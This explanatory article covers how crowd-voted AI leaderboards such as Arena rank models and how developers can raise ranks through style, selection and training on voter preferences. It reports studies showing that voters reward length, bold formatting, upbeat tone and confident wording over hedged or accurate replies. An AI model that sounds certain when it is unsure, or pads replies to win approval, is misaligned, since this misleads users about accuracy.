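# How AI developers can win votes on crowd-judged model leaderboards, and what awards and juries teach about preventing it

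## How votes between anonymous models become a ranking, and what a high rank is worth

A crowd-judged leaderboard ranks AI models by public vote. Visitors type a question, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they like better. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into a rating for each model, which determines its rank. The largest of these leaderboards is Arena, which covers chatbots as well as models that write code, search the web, or make images and video. Developers watch it closely, which gives them a reason to look for ways to raise their models' ranks other than building better models.

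Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was one of several projects at LMSYS, a research collective, and got its own website in 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*). In 2025 it became a company, LMArena. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* names its leaders as Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, both recently postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley, and their adviser Ion Stoica. The company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

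Most benchmarks give a model a fixed list of questions and compare its replies with known answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, the leaderboard's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), pointed out that such questions can leak into models' training data, and that many requests, such as writing a cover letter, have no single right answer. They therefore let users ask their own questions and judge the replies.

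### One battle

Suppose a visitor to Arena asks for help wording a complaint to a landlord. The site sends the request to two models and shows their replies side by side without naming the models. The visitor can vote for either reply, call a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. Arena calls this comparison a battle.

The names appear immediately after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then draws a new pair, even within the same chat, and only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the rankings. Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice, but those votes don't count. Voters could get round the anonymity by asking a model what it is, so in the original system Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mentioned the name of a model or its maker.

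Some models in battles carry code names even after the vote. These are usually unreleased models in private testing, where only the developer sees the results.

### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would be unfair, because models meet different opponents and some pairs seldom meet at all. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model dating from 1952 that gives every competitor one number and predicts each contest from the difference between two numbers. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is:

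P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

The scale is the one used for Elo ratings in chess. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has about a 64% chance, and one rated 200 points above has about a 76% chance. Chiang and colleagues write the same relationship with the natural exponential, and multiplying their coefficients by about 174 converts them into rating points. Adding 50 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models' ratings.

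The ratings are the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. This method can compare models that have never faced each other. If A wins 60% of its battles with B, and B wins 60% of its battles with C, then each lead is worth about 70 points, the two leads add up to about 141, and the formula predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time. The calculation also gives less weight to votes from pairs that the site shows more often, so that being shown often does not by itself raise or lower a model's rating.

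The top of the table is crowded. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, reported in March 2026 that Arena's first-placed model beat the twentieth-placed one 58% of the time. Turning the formula around gives the lead in points:

400 × log10(0.58/0.42) ≈ 56

A gap of fifty-six points over nineteen steps averages about three points a place. A model three points ahead of its neighbour wins roughly 50.4% of their battles, so about 43 extra wins in 10,000 are enough to move up one place. If a developer could persuade two more voters in every hundred to prefer its model, by whatever means, the model would gain about 14 points and climb four or five places. The real gaps are uneven, and the same gain would move a model up more places where several models are almost level.

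Chance alone produces shifts of that size. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model goes on the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about three percentage points either way. That equals about 22 rating points, enough to cover seven places in each direction. With 10,000 votes, the margin shrinks to about seven rating points, which still covers two places. Hays and colleagues put the typical count at thousands to tens of thousands of votes per model, but only tens to hundreds for any particular pair of models.

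Arena therefore publishes a confidence interval with each rating, a range meant to contain the rating that an unlimited number of votes would produce. Chiang and colleagues chose a method for computing these intervals that stays valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula only approximates how people vote. In their analysis of 213,576 early votes, the intervals were wide enough that the model Mixtral-8x7B could have ranked anywhere from 4th to 18th.

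Since November 2025, Arena's leaderboard has shown a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is the model's place when Arena sorts all models by rating, and no two models share one. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst place that the ratings' confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

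In an invented example, three models have intervals of 1494 to 1506, 1490 to 1502, and 1481 to 1489. The first two intervals overlap, so each of those models has a rank spread of 1 to 2 and Arena counts them as tied. The third interval lies wholly below both, so that model has a spread of 3 to 3. The raw ranks are still 1, 2 and 3. The developer of the first model can truthfully call it number one on Arena, although the votes do not establish that it is better than the second.

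### What a vote measures

A vote records that one person preferred one reply to another. A vote from someone who checked the facts counts the same as one from someone who skimmed both replies and picked the friendlier one. The Next Web (2026) described the leaderboard as measuring what people prefer, not whether an answer is factually correct.

Chiang and colleagues compared crowd votes with expert judgments on 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and on another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who saw the prompts and replies without the models' names, spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked claims with a search engine. The crowd agreed with them in 73% to 83% of cases. The experts agreed with one another in 79% of cases for one pairing and 90% for the other, so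 some disagreement is a matter of taste that more careful voting would not remove. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the remaining gap, some five to ten percentage points, to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the crowd's votes against Llama-2-13B, but 87% and 89% of the two experts' votes. Those win rates correspond to a lead of about 250 rating points among the crowd and between 330 and 370 among the experts. Careless votes narrow the gap between strong and weak models, which leaves a smaller gap for any other influence to overcome. The experiment is from early 2024 and used badly mismatched pairs, in which the better reply is comparatively easy to spot. Two models near the top of the current table usually both give competent replies, so a hurried voter probably has fewer substantive differences to judge by.

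A rating also depends on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on recommending films. A real difference in ability can nearly disappear if the questions are easy. The original voters were also an unusual group. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try new models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. They acknowledged that their study covered helpfulness but not safety.

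The votes still have value. It is reasonable to measure preference in a product that people use by choice, and the crowd did pick out the stronger model. But a high rank is weaker evidence of accuracy or capability than it looks, and Arena has begun to measure some of these qualities separately. The trade report *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes new work on factuality and on models that carry out tasks, along with an index of how far models depart from human values in real use.

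### Why developers care

Hays and colleagues write that users rely on such rankings to choose a model, organisations to decide what to buy, investors to decide which laboratories to fund, and researchers to find techniques worth copying. The press treats the rankings as a scoreboard. Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation* recommended them to anyone wondering "who's up and who's down in the AI model world". The Next Web reported in January 2026 that developers and laboratories consult the rankings before releases and product decisions.

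Some of the strongest praise for Arena comes from interested parties such as Felicis, which co-led an investment in the company. Felicis wrote that businesses, consumers and laboratories all regard Arena as the most reliable independent signal of capability. The site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people by January 2024. By June 2026, Arena counted more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users. Those votes are spread across many kinds of task and hundreds of models, so any one comparison still rests on a modest number of them.

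The company has also attracted investors. It announced $100 million of early funding in May 2025. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, which Reuters noted was triple its valuation about eight months earlier. In October 2026 it raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

Most of the revenue behind those valuations comes from AI Evaluations, a service Arena launched in September 2025. Its customers include the laboratories whose models Arena ranks. They receive detailed analyses of how their models fare with Arena's voters, samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure.

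Arena says the service and the ranking are separate. When it launched the service, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method "with no preferential treatment", to reserve a sizable share of battles for publicly available and open-source models, and to keep important datasets public. It also promised flexible pricing for non-profit institutions and makers of open models. Under its rules, a developer cannot have the testing of a public model stopped once it begins, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. The company has released a fraction of the votes and the code that computes the ratings, and it argues that this allows anyone to audit the leaderboard.

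These safeguards protect against the crudest abuse, in which a customer buys a better score. They do less to stop a laboratory from paying for a detailed account of what Arena's voters like and using it to please them, which breaks no rule. Auditors can use the published fraction of the votes to check the method, but not every battle behind a score.

Commercial pressure also works both for and against fair rankings. Constantin notes that the revenue depends on consumption and does not recur automatically, so a dissatisfied laboratory could cut its spending quickly. But a leaderboard would also lose most of its commercial value if people believed its rankings could be bought. Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* describes both pressures at Design Arena, a rival that asks the public to compare AI-generated designs and has ranked laboratories among its customers. It finds that controls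 reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it, and that buyers can leave if they stop trusting the rankings. Research groups have built other crowd-judged leaderboards for narrower purposes, such as GenAI Arena for images and video and SciArena for questions about scientific literature.

### What counts as campaigning

A developer that wants a higher rank can do five quite different things.

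A developer can win votes by making a better model, such as one that reasons more reliably or gets more facts right. People hope leaderboards will reward this kind of improvement, which is not campaigning.

A developer can tune its model's presentation, so that it gives much the same content in a warmer tone or tidier format that voters prefer. It can build several versions of a model, collect votes on each and release the one that scores best. It can seek publicity, which affects who comes to the site to vote and in what mood. It can also resort to dishonest voting, in which people or automated accounts identify its model and vote for it regardless of what it wrote.

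Any of the last four is campaigning, meaning an effort to raise a model's rank without making the model more capable. The line between campaigning and honest improvement is blurred in places, especially for presentation. A well-organised reply is easier to use than a muddled one, so a voter who prefers it is not making a mistake. To tell the two apart, someone can mark the replies for correctness or give the model a task that it either completes or fails. If the model does no better on these tests but wins more votes, the developer has made it more appealing to voters without making it more capable. Choosing between variants is also hard to classify, because the chosen version may really be the best of the batch, but its winning score is usually partly due to luck.

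Film and literary prizes have faced these problems for much longer. Studios and publishers court voters, awarding bodies write rules against the methods they dislike, and campaigners look for what the rules still allow. Psychologists and legal scholars have also studied how judges and jurors go wrong and which remedies help. The comparison with model leaderboards is imperfect, though. Award judges generally know whose work they are judging, so reputation or hospitality can influence them directly, whereas Arena voters learn the models' names only after voting. Many awards also have a fixed list of voters who choose among all the candidates, while anyone can vote on Arena but can't choose which two models to compare.

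## What sways voters besides a better answer

People comparing two chatbot replies notice presentation as well as content. One reply may be longer, sort its advice under headings, or open by praising the question. If those things win votes, a developer can climb a leaderboard by changing how its model writes without making it more capable. How far it could climb depends on how strongly presentation affects voters, which several groups have tried to measure since 2024.

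### Adding style to the rating formula

The usual method adds a few terms to the Bradley-Terry model, which in its basic form predicts each battle from the two ratings and nothing else. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post from August 2024, set out a version that includes four visible differences between the replies: their length, and how many headers, lists and bold passages each contains. If the two models have ratings *a* and *b*, the formula becomes:

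P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = (a − b)/174 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The first part of *s* is the familiar rating difference, and dividing by 174 only converts rating points to the natural exponential. Each *z* stands for one of the four differences. For length, the calculation starts with:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS counted length in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. It divided the difference between two replies' lengths by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520. It then rescaled the result so that one unit of *z* equals one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference between two replies.

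Each γ (gamma) measures how strongly votes follow one of these differences. Raising *z* by one unit multiplies the odds that A wins by e^γ. If two models have equal ratings and γ is 0.1, a one-unit increase moves the odds from even to about 1.105 to 1, so A wins about 52.5% of the time. An extra 17 rating points would give A the same advantage. If γ is zero, votes do not follow the feature.

The fitting procedure estimates the ratings and the γs together. It can separate a model's rating from its style because no model writes the same way every time. If models tend to win more often when their reply is the longer one, the procedure attributes that part of their success to length. The adjusted rating predicts how a model would do against opponents whose replies matched its own in length and formatting. Arena calls this adjustment style control.

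### Length, lists and a friendly tone

In the 2024 votes, reply length mattered more than formatting. LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, which means that a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of battles between equally rated models, an advantage of about 43 rating points. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) were each equivalent to between three and five points. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold text to 0.056. Longer replies contain more of both, so part of the effect of length was attributed to formatting.

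The adjustment explained why the small model GPT-4o-mini had ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low, which was a puzzle at the time. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. On a separate ranking for hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for first.

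A feature with a small average coefficient can still have a large effect on one model's rank. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up only two places, to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it up eight. Its replies evidently differed from its rivals' more in their plainer formatting than in their shorter length.

In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. It counted the emoji in each reply and had one of Google's Gemini models rate the tone of the chatbot's replies in each conversation, using five classes from very negative to very positive. The adjustment moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick down, and moved the more subdued Claude 3.7 up. Positive tone was still strongly associated with winning when Arena removed the formatting terms.

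Arena also published simple win rates by tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 100 rating points, and beat negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative replies beat them 54% of the time, which Arena suspected was because users had asked the chatbot to insult them and liked it when it did. These win rates are not adjusted for which model wrote each reply, so cheerful replies may win partly because some good models also happen to be cheerful.

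The most recent coefficients come from an October 2026 experiment reported in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model. Visitors to a language-modelling conference in San Francisco and people online then compared the chatbots in blind battles. After the first round, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and trained it further for a second round. Huang and colleagues fitted Arena's formula to each round separately.

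| Difference between the replies | LMSYS, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Huang and colleagues, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The first round had 795 votes and the second had 1,096, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for length in the first round runs from −0.036 to 0.370. Bold text seems to have mattered in the first round and not at all in the second, but people's tastes probably did not change that much in two weeks. Length, lists and bold text tend to appear together, so in a small sample the formula can easily attribute the effect of one to another.

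In the raw first-round votes, the longer reply won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other reply and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Style control reduced the gap between the best and worst of the ten trained chatbots from 365 rating points to 208. NVIDIA's own finished version of the model, included in the battles for reference, led the best of the ten by 21 points before the adjustment and was level with it afterwards.

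Huang and colleagues note that Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025. This means Arena adjusts the ranks visitors see to remove its estimate of how much length and formatting affect votes.

### The French study

A more detailed analysis uses votes from Compar:IA, a crowd-judged leaderboard run by the French government. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the site, which opened to the public in October 2024 and requires no account. Schools and universities use it widely, and about 89% of the conversations are in French. Battles work much as they do on Arena, but the voters are more like the general public than Arena's early voters, who were hobbyists and researchers.

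*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, September 2026) analysed 137,293 of the site's votes on 116 models. Zilinskas works on the platform. The study dropped ties and rebuilt each reply as it stood at the time of the vote, because about 11% of the conversations continued afterwards. It then fitted the Bradley-Terry model with style terms, first for formatting alone and then for formatting, length and language together. It reports each coefficient as a percentage change in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation difference between the replies. It used the plain difference in counts where LMSYS used the relative difference, so the two sets of coefficients cannot be compared directly.

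| Feature of the reply | Feature alone | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Bold text had the strongest association with winning of any kind of formatting. In the formatting-only analysis, a reply with one standard deviation more bold text had 19.0% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. Every figure shrinks when the analysis accounts for the other kinds of formatting. Adding length and language shrinks all of them again except the small one for code blocks, and leaves the figure for lists indistinguishable from zero. Some of the shrinkage comes from length, since longer replies contain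 more formatting of every kind. Length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning.

The largest estimate in the full model is for vocabulary variety, which no voter could see at a glance. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it by sliding a 50-word window along each reply and calculating the share of distinct words in each window. Replies that scored one standard deviation higher had 16.8% better odds. The measure is nearly unrelated to length, and the result held when they removed common function words (+11.7%) or capitalised words such as names (+13.3%). They hesitate to call it a taste for rich language, because replies full of specific technical terms also score well.

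Extra length helped most among shorter replies, where an extra standard deviation went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer replies. Voters apparently want more material when both replies are short. Vocabulary variety showed the opposite pattern, with 4.5% higher odds among shorter replies and 16.5% among longer ones.

Much of the raw link between bold text and votes arises because the models that people like tend to use a lot of bold. Bold text goes with 29.1% higher odds of winning if the formula ignores which model wrote each reply, but only 11.0% higher odds if every model gets its own rating. The results also held when Zilinskas and colleagues kept only the battles between randomly chosen pairs, and the side of the screen a reply appeared on made no difference. The data do not identify voters, so nobody can tell whether a few people cast many of the votes.

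Odds that are 11% better equal about 18 rating points. Near the top of Arena's table in March 2026, where Hays and colleagues' figures imply an average gap of about three points, that would move a model up roughly six places. This estimate is rough because it applies an effect from one leaderboard to the gaps on another. It also assumes that bold text causes the votes, and that a developer could make its model use more bold text than its opponents by a full standard deviation in the average battle.

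The adjustments rearranged the French ranking. Controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and a small Mistral model from 9th to 33rd, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b dropped 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Yet the ratings adjusted only for formatting barely differ from the raw ones. Their correlation is 0.985, and the two sets predict different winners in only 5.3% of battles. The models' ratings are so close together that small changes in rating produce large changes in rank.

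Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies its own style control by default, but visitors can switch it off. On 27 July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues found that turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Because the site offers both rankings, either developer could truthfully have quoted its model's higher or lower place.

### A bias to remove, or part of a good answer?

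Zilinskas and colleagues warn against accepting the adjusted French table just because it seems more believable. Many readers would find it so because they expect GPT-5.3 to rank well above 47th, but that expectation comes from other rankings and from reputation. The adjusted table also has odd results, such as placing the cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 4th and the more powerful Gemini 3.1 Pro 27th.

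Whether to prefer the adjusted ranking depends on whether formatting and length make a reply better or only make it look better. On one view, bold type and headings add nothing to what a reply says, so style control corrects for hurried voters who pick the reply that looks thorough. On the other, a reply that is easy to follow is a better reply, and a complete one often has to be longer, so style control penalizes models for answering well.

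Votes cannot show which of these views is right, because both predict the same votes. Suppose a model's replies are always one standard deviation longer than its opponents', and votes follow length as they did in 2024. Voters may be rewarding length for its own sake, or they may be rewarding completeness, with the replies longer because they leave nothing out. The formula includes length but not completeness, so either way it gives the same positive coefficient and lowers the model's rating by about 43 points. That deduction is correct only if voters were rewarding length for its own sake. LMSYS gave the real example of reasoning questions, where a reply that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be right.

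Some of the French results hint at bias. Bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 7.4% higher odds when they had continued the conversation. The association with vocabulary variety weakened much less. This pattern would make sense if people rely on visual cues less once they have seen how each model handles a follow-up. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or a different level of interest, so the comparison proves little.

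Other results suggest that voters like formatting where it is useful. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning for programming requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing tasks. Bold text showed no clear benefit in translations, where it has no obvious purpose. Zilinskas and colleagues also cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, which pooled 103 studies of learning materials with 12,201 participants. It found that, on average, headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had read. Those participants were learning from a text rather than choosing between two, but the result suggests that some formatting helps readers.

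If style control removes bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with tests that have right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such benchmarks, and the formatting adjustment slightly lowered the agreement with all seven. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 with the raw ranking to 0.703 after the formatting adjustment and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The differences are within the margin of error. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose places had changed most on the live site, could not be matched to benchmark scores.

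A smaller experiment by Huang and colleagues had a similar result. In its first round, the correlation between ten chatbots' benchmark results and their human ratings was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. Chatbots that wrote longer replies also kept most of their advantage under style control, with the correlation between typical reply length and rating falling only from 0.78 to 0.72. Either these chatbots really were better, or style control removed too little of the effect of length.

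So the evidence neither supports nor refutes the idea that style control turns a popularity ranking into a ranking of ability. Benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics and code, and don't reward clear explanations, so a ranking could agree with them a little less after style control and still be fairer.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend that leaderboards choose their adjustments in advance, publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and state what each adjustment removes. The gap between a model's two ranks shows how much its place depends on the features measured. A model that ranks 3rd on one list and 24th on the other may have impressed voters with formatting or may have written unusually well-organised replies, but a buyer who sees both ranks knows to investigate. The researchers also want leaderboards to show voters the same content with different formatting,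 assigned at random, to isolate the effect of appearance. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials for the same reason.

Even a perfect adjustment would cover only the features someone had measured. The 2024 formula did not include emoji or tone, and Arena added them after noticing that newer models had become more expressive. The formula's four features also leave out vocabulary variety, which had the strongest association in the French study. A developer who wants votes has reason to optimize for features the current adjustment leaves out.

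Models have changed in the directions that voters like. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, compared Arena battles from the summer of 2024 with battles from April to July 2025. The average reply grew from 563 tokens to 995, and the average number of bold passages per reply rose from about 6 to 18. The share of replies with emoji rose from 2% to 15%, and the share with a positive tone from 12% to 18%. Developers may have been responding to the votes or to their own customers, or building models whose replies contained more information.

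### When the answers contain planted errors

Researchers can get round part of the problem by writing the answers themselves, so that they know which one is better. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, did this with 40 general questions that needed no special expertise. They had GPT-4 answer each question in twelve ways, then checked the answers by hand and edited them where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Six versions ran to about 100 words:

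- a correct answer
- one with a single minor factual error, such as an invented name or a wrong number
- one with about three minor errors
- one with about three major errors
- a correct answer with the occasional spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English
- a correct answer with the frequent grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner

The other six were versions of the same kinds, each about 50 words long. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer to a question about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga, a combination of Flute-playing and Yoga".

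Wu and Aji paired every version with every other, in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons. They paid 377 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge them. The workers lived in the United States, had good records on the site, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. A second group of 20 people judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji call this group experts because each member held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their advantage was in language and care more than in knowledge of the subjects. Wu and Aji then rated each version with the chess formula, on the same scale that Arena uses.

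| Version of the answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Adding three major errors to a long answer lowered its crowd rating by 66 points, while cutting a correct answer to half its length lowered the rating by 121. The crowd therefore rated the long answer with errors 55 points above the short, correct one, which implies that the long answer would win about 58% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The experts preferred the short answer. They took off 270 points for the major errors and 133 for brevity, and their ratings imply that the long answer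 would win only about 31% of the time.

The crowd also penalized bad grammar about as much as factual errors. It gave the long answer with major errors 1025 points and the correct but ungrammatical one 1015. The experts rated the ungrammatical one more than 200 points higher than the one with major errors.

Length also swayed experts. They rated a short, correct answer (1029) about the same as a long one with several minor errors (1024). An invented name or a wrong figure is hard to catch without looking it up, and Wu and Aji found that people in both groups seldom checked facts unless a mistake was obvious.

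They then asked judges to score accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, hoping that a direct question would draw attention to accuracy. This helped when GPT-4 was the judge but not when the crowd was. Asked only about accuracy, the crowd gave short answers with major errors 955 points and short, correct answers 963. These voters seem not to have spotted the errors, and rewording the ballot does not fix that.

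Wu and Aji planted the errors themselves, so we know that the answers containing them were worse. The experiment is weaker evidence about length than it appears. A 50-word answer has room for fewer suggestions than a 100-word one, so voters who preferred the longer answer may have wanted the extra content. Wu and Aji also did not vary bold text, lists or headings, so their experiment does not help settle the dispute about formatting.

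The setting also differs from a leaderboard because Mechanical Turk workers judge other people's questions for pay, while a visitor to Arena has asked a question and presumably wants to know the answer. The volunteers who voted in Huang and colleagues' experiment passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one reply was off-topic. People who choose to vote therefore read well enough to notice when a reply misses the question, but noticing a false detail in a fluent, relevant reply takes more effort.

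### Crowds and experts

The crowd and the experts agreed only slightly more often than chance in individual comparisons. Wu and Aji measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.08 between the crowd and the experts, and 0.51 between the study's two AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude.

Chiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that Arena's voters agreed with experts in 73% to 83% of battles. Much of the gap arises because Chiang and colleagues used pairs in which one model was far stronger, while many of Wu and Aji's pairs differed by a spelling mistake or one wrong number. Wu and Aji's human judges also called many ties, and the kappa includes them. Wu and Aji point out that an earlier study of AI and human judges reported agreement of about 80% without ties and inconsistent votes, and about 60% with them.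 Kappa also subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which a plain percentage does not.

The two results are consistent if crowds notice large differences in quality but miss small ones, such as those between models at the top of a leaderboard. In Wu and Aji's data, the crowd's ratings spanned 170 points from the best version to the worst, while the experts' spanned 330.

### How much voters differ from one another

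A leaderboard also averages over people who want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used an early public set of Arena votes to rank models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted in at least 25 battles, then compared each personal ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which rise or fall a little after every battle, but with the Bradley-Terry model it was 0.04, or almost no relation. The paper concludes that a single leaderboard misleads most users.

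The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. These users asked 59 different questions on average, and the data cover 20 models. If each question led to one battle and a user met every model, that would be about six battles per model. That is too few to judge a model reliably, so even someone with perfectly average tastes would end up with a personal ranking that looked half random. Bradley-Terry ratings are especially unreliable with so few battles, because a model that has won all of them has no sensible upper limit to its rating. Sparse data explain the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 at least as well as the interpretation of Gârbacea and colleagues, which is that the Bradley-Terry model picks up finer individual preferences.

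They have somewhat better evidence that tastes differ. From the topics a user asked about and the way the user wrote, they predicted that person's Elo ratings with 35% less error than by assuming everyone was average, and Bradley-Terry ratings with 12% less. But they tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose the predictor's design by its score on those same 18, so the result looks better than it would on new people.

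Caoui got around having few votes from each person by fitting a single statistical model to all the votes, using English-language battles from 2024 and 2025. It allows tastes to vary from person to person and from question to question. Caoui found that voters broadly agree in preferring AI models that do well on benchmarks. They differ mainly over style: a reply's length, reading difficulty, tone and formatting. Style preferences also depend on the task. Voters liked complex language in replies about mathematics and programming but mostly disliked it in practical advice. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or guidance.

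Voters strongly disliked tentative replies, including those with phrases like "this might help" or "I don't know". Some such replies are merely timid, but in others the model is right to be unsure. A developer could therefore lose votes by training its model to admit the limits of its knowledge, and gain them by training it to sound certain.

Caoui also estimated how much of the growth in chatbots' value to users between July 2024 and July 2025 came from better reasoning, knowledge and similar capabilities, and how much came from tone, readability and formatting. Capabilities accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user and 71% for programming. In practical guidance, tone, readability and formatting accounted for nearly half. These shares depend on an assumption that is also a weakness of style control. Caoui measures accuracy by a model's benchmark scores, not by whether the particular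 reply was correct. If a model's longer or better-organised replies also tend to be its more accurate ones, the estimate attributes to style some of the gain that came from accuracy.

If voters agree about ability but disagree about style, the mix of voters matters most for models whose appeal depends on style. A strong coding assistant should do well with almost any group of voters, but a chatty, enthusiastic model may rank several places higher or lower depending on who votes that month.

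## Tuning a model to please the voters

A developer that knows what voters like can train its model to produce it. Labs use the same training methods to make any chatbot helpful, so using them is not evidence of campaigning for votes.

### The training loop

A developer starts by collecting prompts like those voters send, along with evidence of which replies voters prefer. If its model runs on the developer's own servers during battles, the developer receives every prompt that Arena sends to that model. Singh, Nan and colleagues noted in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers often had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from its model's battles. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.

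The simplest way to use the data is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on prompts paired with good replies so that it learns to write similar ones. A more powerful method is to train a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict the votes. The reward model scores each reply much as the leaderboard rates each model, and the same Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a voter prefers one reply to the other.

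The developer trains the reward model to fit the recorded votes. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the chatbot to write more replies like the high-scoring ones. The developer can test millions of replies this way without waiting for anyone to vote.

A reward model also learns the voters' mistakes. If people voted for longer replies, it gives longer replies higher scores. If they seldom noticed invented details, it is unlikely to give replies lower scores for containing them.

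Before returning to the leaderboard, the developer can test the new version on a substitute such as ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's team picked from users' questions. Another AI model judges the replies. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between results on ArenaHard and rankings on Arena. If the new version does well, the developer can enter it in battles, collect fresh votes and train again. The AI agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment went through this loop openly between their two rounds of voting.

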